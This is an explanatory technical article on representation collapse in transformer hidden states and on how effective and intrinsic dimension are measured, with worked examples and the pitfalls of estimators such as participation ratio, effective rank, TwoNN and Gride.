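# Representation collapse and compression in transformer hidden states during reasoning

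## Hidden states and what "collapse" can mean

"Representation collapse" loosely names several ways in which a neural network's internal vectors come to vary less than they could. The term is common in research on large language models, which compute a vector of several thousand numbers for every word or word fragment they process. As a model works through a problem, these vectors often stay close to a surface of about ten dimensions or fewer. Some researchers treat this narrowing as damage, in which the model has lost distinctions it needs for its next steps. Others treat it as compression that suits the task and removes only irrelevant variation. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because different papers measure different sets of vectors and use the word "collapse" for different events.

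### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and look up a starting vector for each token in a table of vocabulary embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from each token and the ones before it into that token's vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each vector on its own. Each step adds its output to its input vector instead of replacing it. The path that carries the old vector through unchanged is the residual connection (or skip connection), and the running total is the residual stream. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, a token's vector at any depth equals its starting embedding plus the outputs of all earlier steps.

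That total, for one token at one layer, is called a hidden state, and its number of coordinates is the model's width. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measures five open models, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. The intermediate steps it writes before its answer form a chain of thought. Each new token has its own hidden state at every layer, and the sequence of these vectors at one layer over a written solution is a reasoning trajectory. Attention can draw on earlier hidden states at every later step.

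### Four point clouds

Dimension is a property of a set of points, here a cloud of hidden states. "Effective dimension" is a general term for any measure of how many directions the cloud mainly occupies, while "intrinsic dimension" is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. Interpreting either one requires knowing which hidden states are in the cloud, and studies of language models use at least four kinds of cloud.

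A prompt cloud is the set of hidden states for all the tokens of one text at one layer. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) computes the intrinsic dimension of this cloud at every layer for each of 2,244 passages, all cut to 1,024 tokens.

A last-token cloud holds one point per text. Cheng and colleagues used batches of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, and kept only the last token's hidden state from each sequence. They chose the last token because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can contain information about the whole sequence. This cloud describes how a model separates different inputs, but not how the tokens within one input relate to each other.

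Each point in a reasoning trajectory corresponds to one generated token, in order. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded the newest token's state at every step of answers up to 15,000 tokens long. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call such a sequence "horizontal" and contrast it with a "vertical" one, which follows a single token through the layers.

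The vertical kind, a layer path, has few points, and every step applies different weights. Averaging layer paths also makes their steps closer to linear. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) compares individual layer paths with the mean path over all positions that precede a given word. A matrix multiplication plus a constant shift leaves 3% of a step unexplained for the mean path and 17% for an individual path.

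Some studies combine variation between questions with variation within a solution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the hidden states of up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 school mathematics questions into one cloud per layer. A low dimension for that cloud could mean that the questions resemble each other, that the hidden states change little within each solution, or both.

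Training can reduce the dimension of prompt clouds while increasing that of the last-token cloud. Suppose a model has a width of three and reads three prompts of three tokens each. Before training, the tokens of every prompt sit at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), in that order. Each prompt cloud spans a plane, and the last-token cloud is a single point because every prompt ends at (0,0,1). After training, all the tokens of prompt A sit at (1,0,0), all those of prompt B at (0,1,0) and all those of prompt C at (0,0,1). Now each prompt cloud is a single point and the last-token cloud spans a plane. Someone who measured only prompt clouds would report a collapse from two dimensions to zero, while someone who measured only last tokens would report an expansion from zero to two.

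Something similar happens in real models when researchers shuffle the input. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the word order of their texts, and the intrinsic dimension of the last-token cloud fell in the middle layers. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each passage, the dimension of the prompt cloud rose. They also built a last-token cloud from their own passages, and its dimension fell under shuffling, so a difference in texts does not explain the contrast.

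Their explanation is less convincing than the observation. They attribute the high dimension of last-token clouds to weak overlap in meaning between prompts, but then attribute the drop after shuffling to even weaker overlap. Cheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the model processes the grammar and meaning of ordinary text, and the results give final states more ways to differ.

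### Four events called collapse

In its oldest sense in the transformer literature, collapse means that the tokens of a sequence become alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention without residual connections or MLPs drives all token vectors towards one direction, which is called rank collapse. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that the residual connections in deployed transformers generically block it. Milder forms still appear in trained models. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a group of tokens in GPT-2 Medium with a mutual cosine similarity of 1, meaning that they pointed in exactly the same direction, while other tokens pointed in different directions.

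"Collapse" can also mean that different inputs become indistinguishable. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) documents a severe case in a text model trained to predict internal representations instead of words. Partway through training, the model began to map unrelated sentences to nearly the same direction. *TIDE* (2026) describes a local version in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where two words with poorly trained embeddings can end up with almost the same hidden states in otherwise identical sentences.

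Vectors can have a cosine similarity near 1 and still differ substantially between inputs. Graph soft prompting condenses a network of linked facts into artificial tokens for a language model. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) found that these tokens had cosine similarities of 0.985 to 0.998 across inputs, which looks like total collapse. However, the part that differed between inputs was 4–12% as long as the part they shared, and the shared part was 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding. The differing part was therefore about as long as an ordinary word embedding, or longer. Task scores did not reveal the collapse either, since models with equally similar tokens scored very differently.

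Variance can also concentrate in a few directions. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026) calls this dimensional collapse and distinguishes it from complete collapse, in which the vectors are nearly identical. Either can occur without the other. A thousand points spread along a line occupy one dimension, yet each can be far from its neighbours. Ten thousand points in a tiny ball may spread evenly over all 4,096 directions and still be almost impossible to tell apart. Most measures of effective dimension depend on the shape of a cloud of points but not its size, so they would indicate collapse for the line but not for the ball.

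Finally, a reasoning trajectory can settle into a small region or a loop. Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same statements until they reach their length limit. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of identical tokens, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, from one repetition to the next. Their cosine similarity came close to 1 deep into a loop. Simple classifiers could tell looping states from normal ones with about 99% accuracy. If the repeated passage is long and varied, the states within one cycle can still span many dimensions, even though the model is making no progress.

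Hidden states that stop changing can also be a sign of success. Looped language models apply the same block of layers repeatedly before they produce a token. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a model's reasoning as finished when it reaches a fixed point, where further passes no longer change the hidden state.

### Degradation or task-specific compression

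Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, give the clearest statement of the view that narrowing is degradation, meaning the loss of distinctions that the present task or later computation needs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, to multiply five-digit numbers. In the middle layers they saw a drop in matrix-based entropy, a measure that is low when a few directions dominate. Multiplication requires a model to keep carried digits and partial results apart, and they hypothesised that the collapse prevents this.

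Ma and colleagues defend the other reading, task-specific compression, in which variation irrelevant to the task shrinks while the needed distinctions stay usable. Their main evidence is that reasoning trajectories had a low intrinsic dimension, often below ten, while the vocabulary embeddings of the same models had a dimension close to the full width. They conclude that the models keep a rich stock of representations and specialise during inference.

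The comparison does not establish that much, because vocabulary embeddings are only the vectors a model starts from. A model can start with rich embeddings and still lose much of that richness twenty layers later. Ma and colleagues themselves found that a lower dimension did not reliably go with better reasoning, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

The readings make different predictions, including some about probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a given fact from hidden states.

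| | If the narrowing is degradation | If it is task-specific compression |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | Probes fail on facts the task needs, such as a carried digit | Probes recover those facts and fail, if at all, on irrelevant ones |
| Behaviour | Errors cluster on inputs whose states have merged | Accuracy holds on this task; failures appear when the task changes |
| Restoring dimension | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays level, or falls if the added variation is noise |

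None of these tests is decisive by itself. A probe may recover a fact that the model never uses. A training method that raises dimension also changes other things, and any of those changes might explain a gain.

Whether collapse is harmful also depends on the task. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 on each of ten topics, with equal numbers of yes and no answers in every topic. At the last layer, the last-token hidden states fall onto two points, one for "yes" and one for "no", so they vary along a single dimension. A probe can recover every answer from these states but can only guess the topic, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. The position along that dimension carries one bit, while identifying the topic takes about 3.3 bits and identifying the question takes about 10. The collapse is harmless for printing the answer, and restoring the lost directions would not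 help, but it rules out later tasks that need the topic and have only these vectors to work with, such as sorting the questions by subject.

When a follow-up question comes in the same conversation, attention can still reach the hidden states of the earlier tokens, which may well still encode the topic. The model can therefore still have access to information that is missing from one cloud of hidden states.

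Real models have something like this axis. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of true and false statements form two clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they defined a factuality direction as the line between the cluster centres. The hidden states also kept other information. From the path a statement's hidden state took through the layers, they could predict whether the prompt had told the model to answer honestly or to lie.

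Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested how well hidden states from every layer of several models worked for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some middle layer nearly always did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the last layer is too specialised for predicting the next token to do as well on other tasks.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, reproduced this kind of specialisation by training small transformers on 800 inputs. Each input consisted of an identification number, a shade such as dark red and a variant of a shape, and the output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape lay close together. With enough capacity and time, the last layer moved towards an arrangement that depends only on the label, with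 all inputs of one label at a single point and the eight points equally far apart. Such an arrangement would lose the shade and the number. The colour could still be inferred from the label, but a red circle would be no nearer to a red square than to a blue star. Earlier layers could keep the older grouping.

Ideal group centres arranged by colour and shape need four dimensions, one for the two colours and three for the four shapes, while eight equidistant centres need seven. The literature calls the whole process neural collapse, even though the centres spread into more directions than before as the scatter within each group shrinks to zero.

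## How dimension is computed from hidden states

Eight equidistant points span seven dimensions. Real hidden states vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so counting the dimensions they span would usually give the model's full width, or roughly the number of points if that is smaller. Researchers therefore use two other kinds of measure. Spectral measures summarise how the variance of the hidden states is divided among linear directions. Nearest-neighbour estimators use only the distances between nearby points. The two kinds can give very different results for the same hidden states, and so can two spectral measures.

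### From a matrix to a spectrum

A spectral measure starts from a matrix with one row per hidden state and one column per coordinate. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses last-token states from the last layer as the rows. Centring the matrix subtracts the average hidden state from every row. Multiplying the transpose of the centred matrix by the centred matrix, then dividing by the number of rows, gives the covariance matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

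The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions through the cloud of hidden states. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along it, and the eigenvalues in descending order form the spectrum. A centred cloud of N points has at most N − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so the hidden states of a 1,024-token passage can span at most 1,023 directions, even in a model 4,096 wide. A low dimension score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random cloud of the same size.

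If a cloud's only non-zero eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, it is shaped like a cigar, with 80% of its variance along its length and 10% along each of two other directions.

### One spectrum, several answers

The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the cigar this is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5. A straight line gives 1, and a cloud with m equal eigenvalues and the rest zero gives m. The formula appears in many fields, and Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists "concentration ratio", "effective dimension" and "effective sample size" among its other names.

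The effective rank treats each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, p, as if it were a probability. It takes the entropy of the shares and then the exponential of the entropy:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the cigar's effective rank is e^0.64, or about 1.9. Effective rank also equals m when there are m equal nonzero eigenvalues. It is never lower than the participation ratio, which squares the eigenvalues and so gives small ones less weight.

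A third option is to count how many of the largest components (the eigenvector directions) together hold 95% of the variance. The cigar's first component holds 80% and its first two hold 90%, so the count is 3. With a threshold of 90%, the count would be 2.

These three numbers are close for the cigar, but a long tail of small eigenvalues makes them differ widely. Suppose one eigenvalue is 90 and another thousand are 0.01 each. The participation ratio is 1.2, the effective rank is 2.8, and the 95% count is 501. All three are correct, so whether such a cloud is reported as having one dimension or five hundred depends more on the choice of formula than on the cloud.

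Researchers also apply the same formula to different quantities, either the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix or the singular values of the data matrix. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) popularised the effective rank as a way to choose between image models without labelled data. It credits the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007) and applies it to singular values. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the shares are more even and the cigar's effective rank rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Hadfield likewise applies the participation ratio to singular values, which raises the cigar's score from 1.5 to 2.3. Li and colleagues also use the name RankMe, but compute it from eigenvalues. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention. Garrido and colleagues also restrict comparisons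 to runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

### Matrix-based entropy and the effect of centring

Matrix-based entropy starts from the inner products between hidden states instead of the covariances between coordinates. Skean and colleagues multiply the data matrix by its own transpose, which gives one row and one column per hidden state, and convert the eigenvalues of the result into shares p. The entropy of order α is then

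S = ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the order they mostly use, S becomes the ordinary entropy of the shares. For centred data, the shares are the same as those of the covariance matrix, so the cigar has an entropy of 0.64 at order 1 and 0.42 at order 2. The exponential of the first is the effective rank, 1.9, and the exponential of the second is the participation ratio, 1.5, so the two measures differ only in α.

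Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that the effective rank is at most the exponential of the order-1 entropy. The two are equal if both are computed from eigenvalues. If the effective rank is computed from singular values, as in RankMe, it is instead at least as large as the exponential of the entropy. In one example, the effective rank is 2.6 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.9.

Their formula does not centre the hidden states, which can affect the result more than the choice of order. Suppose every hidden state in the cigar also contains the same fixed vector, perpendicular to the three directions of variation and with a squared length of 90. This doesn't change the differences between the states. Centring removes the fixed vector and leaves the effective rank at 1.9. Without centring, the eigenvalues per state become 90, 8, 1 and 1, and the effective rank drops to 1.5. A low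 matrix-based entropy can therefore mean that the states differ in few directions, or only that they share a large common vector. The soft-prompt tokens that looked identical by cosine similarity shared such a vector.

Skean and colleagues compute the entropy on two sets of points. "Prompt entropy" uses the states of all the tokens in one prompt, and "dataset entropy" uses the average token state of each prompt. Dataset entropy and last-token effective rank are not interchangeable, because averaging can hide differences between a prompt's tokens, while last-token effective rank uses only one token per prompt.

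### The decay exponent

Li and colleagues also describe how steeply the eigenvalue spectrum falls. They found that the eigenvalues of language-model states roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). This α is unrelated to the order of an entropy. On a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A large α means that variance concentrates in the first few directions.

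A least-squares line through the cigar's three points gives an exponent of about 2.0. The fit is poor, since a power law with that exponent would give eigenvalues of 8, 2 and 0.9 instead of 8, 1 and 1, and three points are far too few anyway. The exponent is useful for spectra with hundreds of eigenvalues. Unlike the other measures, it does not depend on the model's width. For example, a power law with an exponent of 1 has a participation ratio of about 16 at a width of 100 and about 48 at a width of 4,096, although the two spectra fall equally steeply.

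### Directions that few points use

All of these measures weight a direction by its variance, but a direction with little variance can still matter. Suppose a model doing arithmetic marks a carried digit by moving the hidden state one unit along a direction it uses for nothing else, and does this in 1% of the states in the cloud. That direction has a variance of about 0.01. Adding it to the cigar leaves the participation ratio at 1.5, the effective rank at 1.9 and the 95% count at 3. If training then erased the direction, these values would stay the same even though the model had lost a distinction it needs.

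An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that low-variance directions matter. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance from OLMo-2-7B's representations lowered its accuracy on a science quiz only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 15.5%, and keeping only the top fifty reduced it to 30.8%. Most of the information required for the quiz was therefore outside the directions that dominate a participation ratio.

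### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of points, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate any point on the surface they lie on. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it occupies three linear directions. These methods use the fact that the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, where d is the dimension of the surface.

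TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") is the simplest estimator of intrinsic dimension. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and suppose that the density of points is uniform within this small region. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. In d dimensions, a ball with half that radius has 1/2^d of the volume, so r₁ is less than half of r₂ with probability 1/2^d. More generally, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any number x ≥ 1 with probability x^(−d).

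On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. The fraction is a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The formula doesn't depend on the density of the points, so density may vary across the cloud as long as it is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of hidden states.
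2. Find r₁ and r₂ for each state, and divide to get μ.
3. Sort the ratios and record, for each one, the fraction F of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the dimension.

Because ln μ has an average of 1/d, a shortcut is to estimate d as the reciprocal of that average. If the logarithms of the ratios average 0.1, the estimate is 10.

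With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. Their estimate for a 20-dimensional cloud with a few outliers was only 6.05, because outliers can have very large ratios that change the slope of the fitted line. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised that estimate to 22.16 and hardly changed the other two, so they made this a standard step. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) applies TwoNN to language models in the usual way, making one estimate per layer from the last-token hidden states of 5,000 prompts.

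The maximum-likelihood estimator that Levina and Bickel published in 2004 uses more neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, set out the derivation. Let T₁ to T_k be the distances from one point to its k nearest neighbours. Given T_k, the nearer neighbours scatter evenly through the ball of radius T_k, and the logarithm of T_k/T_j for a randomly chosen one has an average of 1/d. The estimate is the inverse of the observed average:

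d = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))]

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the three logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, and the estimate is 1.3. On a plane, the distances tend to grow as square roots (1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2), which halves every logarithm and doubles the estimate to 2.5. Four neighbours give a rough estimate, so the method combines the estimates from all points.

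The overall estimate depends on how the per-point estimates are averaged. Two points with estimates of 5 and 20 have a plain average of 12.5, but averaging their inverses and inverting the result gives 8. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the inverse average follows naturally from the likelihood of the whole dataset. MacKay and Ghahramani had recommended it in 2005. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses this version for its pooled cloud of generated tokens. With k = 2, the estimator reduces to the shortcut form of TwoNN.

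### Choosing a scale

Noise may affect a dimension estimate based on nearest neighbours more than the underlying surface does. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2, matching the plane. With larger subsets the estimate rose, because neighbouring points were so close that noise made up much of the distance between them.

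Gride, the "generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", widens the neighbourhood without discarding points. It compares the distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour with the distance to its k-th. A ball that holds twice as many points has about twice the volume, so its radius is larger by a factor of about 2^(1/d). A typical ratio of 2 therefore indicates one dimension, and a ratio of 1.07 indicates ten. The exact density of the ratio μ, which Denti and colleagues derived, is

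f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1)]

where B is the beta function, a constant for any given k. With k = 1 this is the TwoNN distribution. For larger k no formula gives the best-fitting d directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. Wider neighbourhoods also make the dimensions easier to tell apart, since the curves for different values of d overlap less as k grows, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates.

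*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) uses a noisy spiral of 5,000 points as its test case. The spiral's true dimension is 1 because a single number determines each point's position before noise is added.

| Method | Neighbours compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 |
| TwoNN, five points kept | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 (interval 0.69 to 4.37) |
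| Gride | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| Gride | 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| Gride | 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| Gride | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

The last estimate is right, but it requires neighbourhoods that hold 30% of the data. The four Gride values also decline without levelling off, so an analyst who did not know the true dimension would have no reason to stop at 1.00.

The usual advice is to look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate barely changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects k this way for each model and training checkpoint. Schulte and Rügamer instead average the estimates from six scales, ranging from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off in widening the neighbourhood.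 A larger region averages out more noise, but the density of points is less likely to be uniform within it. All of these estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high.

### Locally simple, globally spread out

Points on a circle show the difference between local and linear dimension. One number, the angle, locates any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The points spread equally along two perpendicular directions, so their participation ratio and effective rank are both 2.

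The gap between TwoNN and the variance-based measures can be as large as the width allows. For example, the sines and cosines of t, 2t, 3t, and so on up to 50t trace a closed curve in 100 dimensions as the angle t varies. The angle alone determines the position on the curve, so TwoNN gives 1 with enough points. But all 100 directions have equal variance, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 100 and the 95% count is 95.

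The extra directions let a linear probe pick out far more intricate sets of angles. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and classifies a point as positive when the sum exceeds a threshold. On the plain circle, the positive points always form a single arc. On the 100-coordinate curve, they can form up to 50 separate arcs, even though the intrinsic dimension is the same. The reasoning trajectories for which Ma and colleagues report an intrinsic dimension below ten could likewise spread over many more linear directions, which would let later layers make many distinctions.

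Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. If the cigar is a solid cloud, a point inside it can move in three independent directions, and with enough data TwoNN approaches 3, twice the participation ratio. Hadfield gives an example of 1,000 points in a plane with a participation ratio of 1.51 and a TwoNN estimate of 1.94. A participation ratio of 1.51 computed from singular values implies that the cloud is about 3.6 times as spread out along one axis as along the other. The same cloud would have a participation ratio of only about 1.15 if it were computed from eigenvalues.

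Local dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood in which it is measured. The paper on *DADApy*, a software package that implements these estimators, gives the example of a spiral, which can be one-dimensional in a small neighbourhood and two-dimensional in one large enough to include several turns.

### The order of the points

Shuffling the rows of a matrix that holds a reasoning trajectory changes none of the dimensions above, so a measure of the path has to use the order of the rows. Skean and colleagues compute curvature, the average angle between one step and the next. Suppose eight states lie evenly around a circle. If the model visits them in turn, every step turns by 45 degrees. If it visits every third one until it has covered all eight, every step turns by 135 degrees. The points are the same in both cases, so their spectrum and neighbour distances are too. Skean and colleagues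 present curvature and matrix-based entropy as parts of one framework, but the entropy is computed from the eigenvalues alone and cannot distinguish these two paths.

Some measures use the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, sometimes under the name "information volume". Unlike the dimension measures, they change with the overall scale of the cloud of hidden states.

| Measure | Point cloud usually used | What it responds to | What it ignores |
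|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Any cloud, including vocabulary embeddings | Dominance of the largest eigenvalues | Shifts of the whole cloud, if centred; scale; order; nearly all of the effect of rare directions |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | Last tokens of many prompts | Evenness of the whole spectrum | Shifts, if centred; scale; order; most of the effect of rare directions |
| 95% count | Any cloud | Length of the spectrum's tail, up to the threshold | Shifts, if centred; scale; order; directions in the last 5% of variance |
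| Matrix-based entropy | All tokens of one prompt, or one average state per prompt | Evenness of the spectrum and, without centring, the size of the shared vector | Scale; order; most of the effect of rare directions |
| Decay exponent | Last tokens of many prompts | Steepness of the spectrum | Shifts, if centred; scale; order; width; the exact size of any one eigenvalue |
| TwoNN | Last tokens of many prompts | Independent directions of movement at the shortest range, including noise | Shifts; scale; order; the number of linear directions; directions that few points use |
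| Levina–Bickel | Generated tokens pooled over many questions | Independent directions within k neighbours | The same as TwoNN |
| Gride | Last tokens of many prompts | Independent directions at a chosen range | The same as TwoNN, and noise much finer than that range |

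## How the measurements can mislead

Researchers compute all of these measures from a finite sample of hidden states, and the sample can affect the result as much as the model does. A value can be low because the sample has too few points or because successive states in a trajectory resemble each other.

### Small samples

A finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through every point of any dataset, so a one-dimensional description always fits. A dimension estimate is a claim about the larger population the points came from.

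A small sample caps the number of directions that hidden states can span, as described earlier, and it also pulls the participation ratio well below that cap. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the average error:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

Here P is the number of hidden states and Q is the number of coordinates measured. The Q term matters in neuroscience, where an experiment records only some of an animal's neurons. Language-model researchers have every coordinate and can drop it, which leaves the following estimates:

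| Hidden states sampled | Estimate if the true value is 50 | Estimate if the true value is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 476 |

If two clouds of hidden states have true values of 500 and 50, estimates from 100 states of each differ by a factor of only 2.5. Unequal samples can even reverse the order, since 40 states from the first cloud give an estimate of 37, while 1,000 states from the second give 48.

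The 1/P term arises because the usual calculation also compares each state with itself. The denominator of the participation ratio is proportional to the average squared inner product over all pairs of centred states. A state's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner product with most other states, and these self-pairs make up 1/P of all pairs. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over distinct states.

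One test of the correction used a Llama 3 model and the last-token states of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer, but its profile across layers kept roughly the right shape. This is because, under the rule, a higher true value always gives a higher estimate at a fixed sample size. Comparisons between samples of the same size are therefore safer than the values themselves.

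The rule assumes that the states are independent draws with similar lengths. Successive states in one reasoning trajectory are not independent, so a 1,000-token solution may contain much less information about dimension than 1,000 separate prompts.

### Distant neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators have a different problem in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 5,000 points fill a 50-dimensional ball evenly. A point at the centre typically has its nearest neighbour about 84% of the way to the surface. Bringing that neighbour within a tenth of the radius would take about 10^50 points. About 92% of the points also lie in the outermost 5% of the radius. A neighbourhood that extends past the surface gains fewer points as it widens than one wholly inside the ball, so the estimator gives too low a dimension.

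Schulte and Rügamer measured this bias with samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the gap widened as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats its TwoNN estimates as lower bounds, which can support a claim that dimension is high but not that it is low.

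The shape of the point cloud also affects dimension estimates. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) tested six estimators on surfaces of known dimension that bend more sharply in some directions than in others. The average error was 12% for TwoNN, 19% for the Levina–Bickel estimator and 75% for the correlation dimension, which is based on how quickly the number of close pairs grows with distance. According to *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020), small samples lower nearest-neighbour estimates, while curvature raises them.

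### Why rising layer profiles cannot be true dimension

These errors would matter less if they were the same at every layer. Researchers often concede that their estimates of intrinsic dimension are too low, but rely on how the estimates change across layers, typically rising in early layers and falling in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this pattern does not follow the true intrinsic dimension either.

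Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which is what TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and Gride all aim to estimate. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of the population within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = the limit of ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r as r approaches 0

On a plane, the share grows as r², so the dimension is 2.

A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. The proof that such a function cannot raise the pointwise dimension is short:

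1. The function sends every point within r of x to a point within L·r of x's image.
2. The ball of radius L·r around the image therefore holds at least as large a share of the population as the original ball did.
3. As r approaches 0, the ratio of ln(L·r) to ln r approaches 1, so the factor L has no effect on the limit.
4. The share around the image thus shrinks no faster than the share around x, and the dimension is no higher.

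Matrix multiplications, standard activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Ordinary attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. The theorem does not cover discontinuous operations, such as the top-k selection that mixture-of-experts models use to choose a few sub-networks for each token.

Schulte and Rügamer then applied Gride to the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. If the true dimension cannot rise, the bias must change from layer to layer, and the profile is unreliable even for comparing layers. The theorem also holds if the data lie on several disconnected surfaces, such as one per image category. In image networks, the estimates rose even within single categories.

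For language models, they prove the stronger result that the true dimension of the hidden states is zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts and the hidden states they produce can be listed one after another, and any set that can be listed this way has dimension zero. This holds for any deterministic model, whether or not its layers are Lipschitz, so the exceptions for attention and top-k selection do not matter. Every positive estimate is therefore wrong if it is meant as the pointwise dimension.

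This affects theories that treat hidden states as points on a continuous surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) models each layer's states this way, using a smooth surface, and estimates its dimension at 1–3% of the width in six small models. The zero result does not refute this model, because separate points can lie on a smooth surface. However, the same points also lie on surfaces of other dimensions, and choosing between them requires assumptions about smoothness.

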